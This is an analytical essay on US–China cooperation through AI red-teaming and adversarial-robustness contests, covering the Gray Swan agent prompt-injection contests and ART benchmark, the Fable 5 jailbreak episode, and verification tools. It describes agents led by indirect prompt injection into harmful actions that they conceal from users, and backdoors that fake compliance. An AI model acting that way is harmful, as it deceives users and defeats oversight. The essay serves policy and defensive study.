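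The organisers built a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) from the contest's results. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, which left 4,700. They ran these attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules for nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

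The successor contest did include Chinese models. Their developers had released them with open weights, so the organisers could test them without the companies' involvement. The organisers designed the 41 scenarios with the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times.

Both countries have reason to care about the contest's results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that attacks that beat the most resistant model, an American one, also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A set of nearly identical attacks succeeded on nine models. The researchers infer that the weakness lies in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. If so, a Chinese developer could learn a good deal about its own model from attacks on an American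 one.

But it probably won't receive them. The organisers gave the full dataset to the British and American government institutes. Each partner company received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. The public received the testing software without most of the attacks, plus 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that had not worked on any closed model.

That sensibly avoids helping criminals attack widely used products, but it treats the two countries differently. American companies can study how people broke the Chinese models, whereas Chinese companies can see only a selection that is useless against the closed American ones. Anyone who wants to attack Qwen can also read the 95 examples. The treatment differs because Qwen's weights are public, not because Alibaba is Chinese, and Meta's open-weight model was also in the data that all partners shared. But as long as the leading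 Chinese models are open and most of the leading American ones are closed, the effect is much the same as if the data were divided by nationality.

The contest has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection, which had no role in the original contest, used the scenarios to test its own model and included the tests in its safety reporting. It is also co-sponsoring a further three-week public challenge with other developers.

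### What a shared benchmark settles

Two laboratories that disagree about which model is safer may mean different things by "safe". A benchmark gives them a common definition of failure. In the 2021 contest on ImageNet pictures, an attack failed if people no longer recognised the object, even if it fooled the classifier. This rule made a large difference to the ranking. GoodAdv had the lowest attack success rate of the top five teams in both automatically scored stages but came second overall because its pictures looked good.

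Testing agents requires a more elaborate definition of a successful attack. In most scenarios of the later Gray Swan contest, a program first checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then rated the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user, and an attack had to score above 7 on each. The researchers chose 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Another organiser could reasonably have picked 6 or 8, but the exact threshold matters less than everyone using the same one. Otherwise, an American and a Chinese developer could both report low failure rates but define failure differently. Yuyuan Tantian's proposal for a common scale of AI risks would also require shared definitions, but governments would have to agree on them and the stakes would be far higher.

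Common definitions make results comparable only within one benchmark. Participants succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts in the 2025 challenge and 3.2% in the later one. This drop doesn't show that agents became safer, because the scenarios and models had changed and the second contest counted an attack only if it met stricter conditions. The figures also don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Attackers in the second contest could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a criminal usually can't do.

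### How a benchmark decays

A benchmark loses value as people use it, partly because of *overfitting*, when a method gets better at the particular test without getting better at the task behind it. The 2021 hosts guarded against this by replacing the target models between stages. In the ImageNet contest, the team Advers had the highest score of the eventual top five on the first set of classifiers, with 87.8 points, but fell to 66.3 on the second set and finished fourth. The winner fell only from 82.0 to 74.9. The second set was also harder, so overfitting doesn't explain the whole drop, but it may explain why some teams lost so much more than others. In the other contest, the leading team stayed first throughout, which suggests that its method worked on defences the team had never seen.

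Leaked test data causes a similar problem. If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's exact attacks, deliberately or by accident, the model may resist those attacks but still fail against slightly different ones. Its score then improves much more than its safety. For this reason, the ART paper plans a private leaderboard.

*Saturation* occurs when nearly everyone gets the same result. In the 2021 contest on defended classifiers, the final scores of the top six attacks ranged from 50.887 to 51.104, a gap of about 330 of the 150,000 trials. The third-placed team had worked out that the scores were so close because about half the pictures were easy to attack and another 40% were almost impossible, which left the teams competing over the remaining tenth. A benchmark can also be saturated because all the models fail. ART barely distinguishes between models when up to 100 attempts are allowed,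 but it still does with a single attempt, when models fail on between 20% and 60% of behaviours.

Security benchmarks go out of date faster than most AI benchmarks because attackers and defenders keep adapting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* points out that new attacks have easily got past defences whose developers had reported a 0% attack success rate. Its solution is to repeat the contest with new scenarios and current models, which is expensive but keeps the test up to date.

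Keeping the attacks private also slows a benchmark's decay, because publishing them lets people overfit, but it makes the benchmark harder for rival countries to share. Researchers in both countries could use the older image benchmarks in full because the pictures and attacks were public, but they can share only parts of the newer ones. Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark for others on request, so a Chinese developer could ask. The developer would then have to show an unreleased model to a company that works closely with the British and American governments, or wait until the model was public.

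### Would the methods have spread anyway?

Researchers in both countries read each other's papers, with or without a contest. Tsinghua's team did not need one to learn about the attacks by Goodfellow and Kurakin, and the Chinese winners of 2021 built on published rivals and predecessors of AutoAttack. Software has spread in the same way. Gray Swan's researchers used Alibaba's Qwen models to help sort the attacks from both of their contests, and needed no arrangement with Alibaba. The momentum attack, a simple change to a well-known method, would probably have spread beyond Beijing without a contest.

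We can't know what would have happened since 2017 without the contests, but for methods the objection seems mostly right. The contests added evidence that the methods worked, and they influenced what people worked on. In their paper, the Tsinghua researchers tested their attack on seven classifiers they had picked themselves, while in the contest it faced more than a hundred defences built by strangers who wanted to beat it. A reader in California with no way to judge an unfamiliar laboratory had much better reason to believe the contest result. As an example of the contests' influence on research, the 2021 cap on computation led the winners to a way of testing defences that used unusually little of it.

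The objection is weaker for the language-model contests, because their most valuable product would not otherwise have existed. It is a large collection of attacks that independent people made against many companies' models under the same rules. No laboratory would have published it in an ordinary paper, and few could have assembled it alone, because laboratories can't normally test their competitors' unreleased models. But most of the collection has gone to the organisers' partners and two Western governments, so the contests that added most to the field have passed comparatively little of it to China.

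## Do competitions build reputations and contacts that last?

A contest can give researchers knowledge of one another as well as methods and data. *Recognition* means that strangers learn from a ranking who is good at something. *Acquaintance* means that people deal with each other directly, for instance at a workshop or on an organising committee. *Lasting collaboration* means that they go on to write papers together, visit each other's laboratories or take jobs there. Any contest that publishes a ranking produces some recognition, but the winner and the runner-up may never speak to each other.

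### Whom a ranking makes known

Tsinghua's three wins in 2017 gave other laboratories a reason to take its work seriously. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), researchers at Facebook and Johns Hopkins University tested their new defence against the five strongest attackers from the 2017 contest. They could rely on the ranking to identify which attacks were worth resisting.

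Recognition depends on knowing who is behind an entry, and often only the organiser does. Nine teams won prizes in the online part of a 2018 contest at GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking event. GeekPwn (2018) named the members of four in its results and listed the other five only as Labmem2018, NorthwestSec, Teaflow, RNG and Kunlin. Gray Swan's later leaderboards had the same limitation. A team can build a reputation under one name if it keeps using it, as the Johns Hopkins researchers did with "IYSWIM" in 2017 and 2018, but a foreign laboratory can't easily invite people it knows only by a username.

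A winning team's nationality can also be a misleading guide to which country's laboratories are ahead. GeekPwn describes the two members of IYSWIM in 2018 as a Facebook researcher and a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, but Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger* presented the team's victory as a Chinese one.

### CAAD 2018, a contest run jointly

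The GeekPwn contest, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), is a good test of whether contests create contacts, because Americans and Chinese ran it together. Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, two of the 2017 organisers, launched it with Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. KEEN, the security company that runs GeekPwn, hosted it. Kurakin and Song were due to sit on the panel of advisers and judges with Jun Zhu of Tsinghua and the director of GeekPwn's laboratory, according to TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), which GeekPwn sponsored.

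Zhu was also the Tsinghua team's instructor. A judge with his own students in the contest would be a problem between rivals who distrust each other, although Zhu's students won none of the online tracks.

*CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes rules nearly identical to those of 2017, so entrants could build directly on the earlier teams' published code. Nearly a hundred teams entered online. Sharma, Le and Alzantot won both attack tracks and came third in defence, earning $38,000 of the $100,000 in prizes. Moustafa Alzantot was a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tsinghua came second in targeted attacks and in defence, and third in non-targeted attacks.

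The Facebook and Johns Hopkins researchers won the defence track. The scoring was stricter than in 2017, since a defence got credit for a picture only if it withstood every attack on that picture. Their classifier withstood all 48 attackers on 50.6% of the pictures, about ten percentage points more than Tsinghua's.

The competition also had two live rounds, where entrants could meet. In August, six teams attacked one another's defences at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Tsinghua won, ahead of teams that included students or graduates of Yale and Cornell. KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) reports talks by researchers from Tsinghua, the University of California and the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu. In Shanghai in October, IYSWIM won and Tsinghua came third. The winners altered a picture of the host, Jiang Changjian, so that Amazon's celebrity recogniser labelled him as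 Arnold Schwarzenegger.

GeekPwn and KEEN were promoting their own event, and they don't report whether the teams talked to each other offstage. Better evidence comes from what the same people did later.

### What organisers and entrants did next

Song and Zhu worked together again in 2021, when both were faculty organisers of the workshop that accompanied the Tsinghua and Alibaba contests, according to CVPR. Bo Li, who had given a talk at GeekPwn in Las Vegas, was also a faculty organiser, and Yash Sharma, from CAAD's winning team, served on the programme committee. The link to Berkeley also makes it clearer that the 2021 contests had some Western involvement, since the workshop presented them as part of its programme. The workshop took place on Zoom, so people had less chance to get to know each other than at the live rounds in 2018.

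Former rivals met at other workshops too. Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins was on the team whose defence came second to Tsinghua's in 2017. He was later an invited speaker at ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021), a workshop that three Tsinghua researchers organised with colleagues from Berkeley, Michigan and Tübingen. Xie and his doctoral adviser, Alan Yuille, also gave talks at a workshop at ICCV (2021), a computer vision conference. RealAI sponsored that workshop. Dong and colleagues list the company as a second affiliation for both Zhu and his student Yinpeng Dong, another of the 2017 winners. Dong helped organise the workshop and its successors in 2022 and 2023.

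These people knew each other for several years, but the joint contest reports are poor evidence that they did research together. The 2017 report, by Kurakin and colleagues, has 23 authors, including six at Tsinghua and 12 at American universities, American companies or Baidu's US laboratory. A database of co-authors would record 72 new links between Tsinghua and the United States. But each leading team described its own method in its own section, so two people could be co-authors without ever having exchanged a message.

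*Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the report on the contest Kurakin helped run in 2018, came about in a similar way. The three tracks had 352, 96 and 63 participants, and the organisers invited the top three entrants in each to describe their approaches. Dong and Kurakin were again among the 24 authors, five of whom were at Tsinghua. So even this limited contact reached only a few of the participants.

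Dong's list of publications, hosted by Tsinghua University, contains about 60 works from 2018 to August 2024. Kurakin co-authored two of them, both contest reports. Apart from the 2017 report, the list includes nothing Dong wrote with Goodfellow or the Johns Hopkins team, and Song and Li do not appear on it. But Dong did write research papers with Alibaba staff who helped organise the 2021 contest, one published that year and another in 2024. In that case, partners who were both in China organised a contest and did research together, though they may have been collaborating before the contest.

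Dong doesn't appear to have moved abroad after his wins either. He took a doctorate at Tsinghua and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher, and he interned at Tencent in 2018. He also had an internship from 2017 to 2020 through a programme run by the American chipmaker NVIDIA, but his page doesn't connect it with the contest. His colleagues may have had different experiences.

At least one contest entry, the winner of the 2021 contest on ImageNet pictures, led to a paper by researchers in China and North America. Hongyang Zhang, the team's member in North America, had co-written the 2018 report while at Carnegie Mellon University. But the winners entered as a team, so the contest gave existing partners a project rather than introducing them.

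All this evidence is anecdotal and covers only a few unusually successful people. It would not include someone who entered once, finished 60th and became friends with a foreign competitor.

### Why a rival might believe a contest record

Even an incompetent laboratory can easily claim to be good at finding weaknesses in AI models, but placing high in a hard contest takes a lot of work and is difficult without skill. Economists would call such a result a *costly signal*, an action that is informative because people who lack the relevant quality would find it too expensive or difficult to imitate.

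Repetition strengthens the signal. Suppose that a strong team has probability $p$ of finishing in the top three and an ordinary team has probability $q$. After $n$ such finishes, an observer should revise the odds that the team is strong as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{n}$$

If $p$ is 50% and $q$ is 5%, one top-three finish multiplies the odds by 10, and three finishes multiply them by 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a series of good results is much harder to dismiss as luck than a single one. The next table gives the actual records of the two groups that met most often. A dash means the group did not take part or is not among the listed winners.

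| Contest | Tsinghua | Johns Hopkins and partners |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS, 2017 | First in all three tracks | Second in defence |
| GeekPwn live round, Las Vegas, August 2018 | First | – |
| GeekPwn live round, Shanghai, October 2018 | Third | First |
| CAAD online, 2018 | Second in two tracks, third in one | First in defence |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Second in untargeted attacks | – |
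| GeekPwn live round, October 2019 | First | – |

The formula assumes that the results are independent, but they are not, because the same few people kept entering contests with similar rules. A method that suited those rules would have helped them each time. Much of Tsinghua's record also comes from Dong's own page, which is a list of successes, so an observer can't tell how many contests the team entered and lost. Still, the table leaves no reasonable doubt that both groups were skilled.

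But a contest record is hard-to-fake evidence of competence only, not of honesty, discretion or good intentions. A government may even see a rival's skill as a reason not to cooperate. Displays of skill can also alarm the contestants' own government, and in 2018 China began to discourage its security researchers from entering some overseas contests.

The record is more useful to someone who has already decided to talk. An American laboratory that wanted a Chinese view of a new attack could tell from these results that Zhu's group was worth asking. It could probably have learned the same from the group's papers, but a university administrator or an official can read a ranking without the subject expertise needed to judge a paper.

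### Were the contacts there already?

Many of the people who met through these contests already had links to the other country. Dong was a visiting student at Carnegie Mellon in the summer of 2016. Goodfellow demonstrated an adversarial example at GeekPwn in 2016, a year before he helped organise the NIPS contest. Weilin Xu, who showed in Las Vegas how to deceive a self-driving car's cameras, was a doctoral student at the University of Virginia and an intern at a Baidu laboratory. If the people who enter contests and attend the workshops already have such links, they might have met anyway.

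The contests may still have contributed. Goodfellow's earlier visit may have made CAAD possible, and CAAD then gave Song and Zhu a task to share. Organising CAAD may have led them to organise the 2021 workshop, but the sequence of events fits equally well with two prominent professors in a small field ending up on the same committee anyway.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare entrants with similar people who did not enter. The comparison group might be scientists who published on adversarial examples in the same years, at the same stage of their careers and with as many foreign co-authors. If $Y$ is the average number of US–China joint papers per person per year, the estimated effect of entering is

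$$(Y_{\text{entrants, after}}-Y_{\text{entrants, before}})-(Y_{\text{others, after}}-Y_{\text{others, before}})$$

If entrants went from 0.2 joint papers a year to 0.5, while non-entrants went from 0.2 to 0.4, only 0.1 of the entrants' 0.3 increase would be attributed to the contest, because joint papers were becoming more common anyway. The count would have to exclude the contest reports, or every invited team would seem to have found new collaborators.

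This method can't fully correct for motivation, since people who enter may already have been about to look for partners abroad. The rule for inviting co-authors offers a better comparison. In 2018 the third-placed team in each track was invited to help write the report but the fourth-placed team was not, although the two may have been almost equally good. In the 2017 defence track, third and fourth place were only 0.3 percentage points apart. If teams just above the cutoff later worked with foreign colleagues more often than teams just below it, the invitation would be the likely reason. One contest has too few teams near the cutoff, so the study would have to combine many contests with similar rules.

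It would also need to count visits, jobs and invitations to speak, because people can work together for years without publishing. It would need the entrants' real names and countries too, which organisers are best placed to supply. Gray Swan pays its prizewinners, so it presumably knows who many of its best attackers are, but some of them may have chosen usernames to hide their identities from everyone else.

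## What can a competition not carry, and could better rules change that?

A contest can show rivals which attacks work and who is good at finding them, but it can't give them a shared view of the threats, the use of each other's frontier models, an honest account of past accidents, or the tacit knowledge of an experienced team. Better rules would narrow some of these gaps, but others are inherent to contests.

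### Joint threat modelling

The organisers of the 2017 contest had to fix the threat model before anyone entered, because entrants can't compete unless they face the same problem. If two countries wrote a threat model together, most of the work would be choosing the problem, which in a contest is done before the entrants start.

This matters because a contest measures only one part of a danger. A rough estimate of the harm to expect in a year is

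$$H=\sum_i n_i\,s_i\,d_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of attempts at attack $i$, $s_i$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and $d_i$ is the damage from each success. A contest estimates $s_i$ for the attacks its rules cover, but does not estimate $n_i$ or $d_i$.

In this invented example, criminals try 1,000 times a year to trick companies' AI agents into paying fake invoices. They succeed 10% of the time and take 10,000 dollars with each success, for a total of 1 million dollars a year. A contest that leads developers to halve the success rate saves 500,000 dollars a year. Someone also uses AI to attack a power grid once every 50 years on average. Each attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a successful one does 100 billion dollars of damage. The contest does not reduce this expected harm, which is 400 million dollars a year.

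Governments use secret intelligence about their enemies to estimate how often someone will attack. To estimate the damage, they need detailed knowledge of their own infrastructure, which Bucknall and colleagues expect few governments to share with a rival. Biology has a similar problem. A realistic threat model has to identify the steps at which an attacker would currently fail, and an attacker could use that list to decide what to work on.

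An organiser could ask entrants to propose threats as well as solve them. But each side would submit only the threats it was comfortable discussing, since naming its worst fear would reveal its weaknesses. It would probably work better to have teams from both countries analyse a fictional city with a published plan of its power grid and hospitals. Judges could then compare the dangers that each team ranked highest. Each side would learn how the other reasons about threats, but not whether either country's real grid was as fragile as the fictional one.

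### Access to frontier models

American developers keep their best models from users in China. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* does not include China in its list for developers. The company may block the accounts of people who use its models in unlisted places or offer access to others there. A contest website that relayed messages from Beijing to an OpenAI model would seem to be offering such access, so its organiser would need OpenAI's permission.

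Anthropic's ban depends on ownership as well as location. Chinese companies had been getting around the regional restrictions through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic said it was worried partly about *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). It also argued that the law in countries like China can force a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer. If so, a good contest record doesn't help a Chinese laboratory get access, because Anthropic is objecting to the laboratory's legal obligations rather than its staff.

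The US government can impose a stricter ban. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

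Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce that code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

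If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something a Chinese model could already do. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its test covers only the reported technique.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that it had relaxed them (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but the end of the order did not change its own restrictions on China. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

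The order lasted less than three weeks, but it affects how an organiser should plan a contest. The developers' regional lists exclude people in China, which an organiser could get around by holding the contest in Toronto. An order based on nationality would also exclude a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley and a Canadian organiser.

### Incident data and intentions

Contest entrants submit their best work. A developer whose agents broke into another company's systems has useful information about what can go wrong, but contest organizers don't ask for it, and sharing it wouldn't raise the developer's place on a leaderboard. Bucknall and colleagues note that the public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and they think data on incidents that never become public may be crucial for estimating risk.

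Some of this information already goes to the US government. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government, but not China, that it would give notice of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them.

A prize for disclosing incidents would be hard to run. The organiser would have no hidden test set to check reports against, and a developer could report a trivial incident while concealing a serious one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest the more modest step of agreeing on a common definition of an incident, so that the two countries' records are comparable. The two sides would also have to agree on what a report should contain and who should receive it. A contest could help only by supplying practice cases, such as a simulated break-in that teams from both countries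 classify on a draft scale.

Contest entries don't reveal intentions either. A team that wins a contest in preventing sabotage could also carry it out.

### Tacit knowledge, and the history of nuclear locks

A contest report describes the winning method but usually leaves out most of the ideas that failed, and the signs that led the team to give up on one idea and persist with another. Newcomers learn these by working beside someone who knows them. An organiser who keeps entrants apart so that they don't have to trust one another also prevents this kind of learning.

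Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explains in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why rivals find such knowledge hard to share. He asks why states only sometimes succeed in helping a rival make its nuclear weapons safer, even though an accident would endanger both. He argues that success depends on how complex the technology is, as well as on whether a state wants to help.

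An outline is enough to share a simple device, because the recipient's engineers can build their own version from it. The two sides don't have to work together, and the giver reveals very little. Sharing a complex device also requires tacit knowledge. Experts have to meet repeatedly, ask detailed questions and look at equipment, and the answers can reveal how the weapons work. Both governments therefore need some trust before they allow these meetings, and that trust usually has to come from earlier contact between the scientists.

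The history of Permissive Action Links, the nuclear locks whose basic designs the United States gave the Soviet Union, includes both cases. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. The early models were little more than combination locks that kept a weapon from arming without the right code. A Soviet engineer who heard the idea could design a lock for a Soviet weapon without seeing an American one, and the Americans didn't need to inspect the result.

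Engineers built the later locks deep inside the warhead so that a thief couldn't bypass them, and some locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. It is hard to explain such a lock without explaining the warhead around it, and anyone who helps install one needs to know how the recipient's warhead works.

The United States declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials reportedly worried that an American device might contain a secret switch to disable their weapons. Sharing such a device requires the giver to trust the recipient's discretion and the recipient to trust the giver's intentions.

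American and Russian scientists got further with complex work, but they had more contact to build on. During the Cold War they developed ways to verify nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, and in the 1990s they visited each other's weapons laboratories.

Ding's argument rests on a few cases in which political relations changed along with the technology, so Washington might have refused China even a simple lock in the 1990s. But the argument is plausible because it explains why the United States helped the Soviet Union at one of the most dangerous points of the Cold War but later hesitated to help less hostile countries.

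Close technical contact with China was possible in some fields. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that cooperation on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety followed the political opening of the early 1970s. He says the United States led in all of these fields, while China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn". When one side is so far ahead, most of the tacit knowledge flows to the other. Judging by Tsinghua's contest record, the two countries are closer in attacking and defending AI models, so each could learn from working with the other.

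### Which AI safety techniques are like the early locks?

For a technique to resemble the early locks, a rival must be able to use it from an outline that does not reveal how the giver's own systems work. The giver should also be better off if the rival uses it. This table gives rough assessments of five examples against these criteria.

| Technique | What an outline passes on | What it leaves out |
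|---|---|---|
| Resizing a picture at random before classifying it | Almost the whole method | Little |
| Setting a safety filter to block some requests that are probably harmless | The principle and its cost to users | The filter, its training data and its exact threshold |
| A common scale for how serious a jailbreak is | The criteria | The expertise to apply them in fields like biology |
| Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons | The general procedure | The questions, and how experts judge the answers |
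| Hardware that checks how much computing power went into a model | What the device should prove | The design of the chip it protects |

Random resizing came from the second-placed defence in 2017. It is easy to share, but it wouldn't help the recipient much, because stronger attacks soon beat most defences of that generation.

The safety filter is a better match for the early locks. Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It set them to block many probably harmless requests, so that someone who slipped slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic published this idea with diagrams, so developers in China can copy it without seeing the classifiers. Americans would benefit if a Chinese developer did so, because criminals could misuse a Chinese model against them.

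But an outline doesn't give another developer a working filter. After the Amazon report, Anthropic worked with the US government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Another developer would have to find its own balance between blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests, and would learn faster from the people who had already done it.

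Anthropic is drafting the proposed scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A contest could provide evidence about the range of attacks and the effort involved. It would provide less evidence about the gain over existing tools, because that depends on what skilled attackers can already do.

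Some simple ideas aren't safe to share. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues use this as an example of an *elicitation technique*, a way to draw out a model's best performance. Testers need such techniques to discover whether a model is dangerous, but a rival could use the same sentence to make its own models more capable. The early nuclear locks were unusual because they were simple and did nothing except restrain the weapon.

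### How four areas of research compare

Bucknall and colleagues consider how their four risks apply to verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They reason from examples and do not measure the risks. This table summarises their reasoning.

| Area | Advances everyone's capabilities | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
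|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely if the tool only confirms a known property | Avoidable if all parties already know what it checks | Possible, such as the design of chips or the security of a data centre | A partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal where knowledge is shared | Avoidable by leaving out national security topics | No access to AI systems, though a state may bend standards in its favour |
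| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Less likely to go unnoticed on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misused computing power, or a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase scores | Possible through elicitation techniques | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased content | Limited for a shared dataset, greater for joint tests with privileged access |

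The researchers rate infrastructure and evaluations as harder for rivals to cooperate on than the other two areas, but they say states shouldn't necessarily avoid them. The table shows why a contest is one of the safer forms of evaluation. A contest can use a shared dataset and keep entrants away from the systems that run the tests, while a joint exercise may have to give each side access to both.

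Verification is unusual in the easier group because a state has a strong reason to cheat. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power they use to train a model, and jointly build a tool to check compliance. An engineer working for one country could make the tool accept a false record in a particular format. The other country would then believe its rival was keeping to the limit even when it was not, which is worse than having no tool and staying suspicious.

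Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, for example by publishing the code and offering large *bug bounties* (payments to people who report flaws). A student in a third country might then find a backdoor that one government's engineers missed. This would reduce the need to trust the partner's intentions, though it wouldn't remove the secrecy around chips and data centres.

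### What better rules could change

Organisers can already use open-weight models as targets, as the second Gray Swan contest did. This avoids the regional bans, because entrants can download a model and attack it on their own computers. Researchers in both countries could run the same attacks and check each other's results.

An open-weight model isn't a full substitute for a frontier system, even if it is almost as capable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards. Some of these, such as classifiers and the monitoring of customers' accounts, are outside the model. Someone who attacks downloaded weights doesn't face these external safeguards unless the organiser recreates them. Publishing a successful attack is also riskier when the target is open, because the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

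Organisers could also hide entrants' names from the developers of closed models, just as Gray Swan already hides the models' names from entrants. That would stop a company from judging a report by the reporter's nationality. Organisers could also limit the number of messages each entrant can send. Participants in the second Gray Swan contest made about 585 attempts each on average. A lower limit would make distillation harder by giving a would-be copier less material, but entrants would also miss attacks that need many tries.

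Anonymity doesn't solve the legal problem and may make it worse. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. An organiser could check passports and withhold the names from the developer, but if another order like June's came into force, the organiser would have to exclude the foreigners it had identified. A developer could exempt a contest from its own regional ban, but not from a government order.

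A neutral host, such as an institute in a third country, could hold the hidden test set. American and Chinese researchers could each contribute half of the questions, and the host could score the halves separately. If a Chinese team got 95% on the Chinese half and 60% on the American half, while other teams did about equally well on both, the host would have reason to suspect a leak. Each side could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions in advance, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. This would prove that the questions hadn't been switched, but it couldn't show whether anyone had read them beforehand.

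The host would protect the test set better than it could protect the entrants' access to models. The June order would have covered a Singaporean host's staff as well as Chinese entrants, because all are foreign nationals. Bucknall and colleagues report early evidence that a secure testing environment can keep test data private. With such a system, a developer could run the secret questions on its own computers and send back only the answers. The host would then have to verify that the developer had tested the model it named.

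### A contest to break a verification tool

An organiser could combine several of these repairs with the idea of bug bounties. Suppose a neutral host wants a tool that can check a claim that a developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset. The host trains many small models on public data, adding some forbidden data to the training data for half of them. Each model comes with a record of its training.

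Some teams write *verifiers*, programs that read a model and its record and check whether the record is true. Other teams act as forgers, who receive models trained with forbidden data from the host and write false records that omit that data. As in 2017, the host tests every verifier against every forger's entry and runs all the programs in isolated containers.

A verifier that rejected every record would catch all the cheats and be useless, so the score has to count both kinds of mistake. It should also reflect the worst attack, because a state that wanted to cheat would use the best forgery it could find. For a verifier $v$, the host could use

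$$\text{score}(v)=1-\max\Big(R(v),\ \max_{a\in A}F(v,a)\Big)$$

where $R(v)$ is the share of honest records that the verifier rejects, $A$ is the set of forgers, and $F(v,a)$ is the share of forger $a$'s false records that it accepts. If a verifier rejects 4% of the honest records and accepts 2% of most forgers' records but 35% of one forger's, it scores 65%. An average over the forgers would have made it look almost perfect.

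The host then publishes the code of the best verifier and offers a prize to anyone who finds a backdoor in it. If nobody claims the prize, the code may be clean or the search may have been poor. To tell the difference, the host can plant flaws of its own before the search begins and count how many the searchers find.

For example, a government might start by thinking there is a 20% chance that its rival has hidden a backdoor. The host plants 20 flaws, entrants find 18 of them, and nobody finds anything else. If a real backdoor would have been as easy to find as the planted flaws, entrants had a 90% chance of catching it, and the chance that one remains is

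$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.2\times 0.1+0.8}\approx 2.4\%$$

A state's engineers would probably hide a backdoor better than the host hid its flaws. If the entrants had only a 30% chance of finding such a backdoor and found none, the chance that one remains is about 15%, not much lower than at the start. The host should therefore ask skilled people from both countries to plant the flaws, and some of the flaws should be very hard to find.

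This contest would do little to advance AI capabilities in general. The models are small, the data are public, and a verifier confirms a fact about a model without making the model more capable. The published code would give neither country much advantage over the other, although a forger might learn from it how to deceive weaker verifiers already in use. A government team could still keep its best forgery out of the contest.

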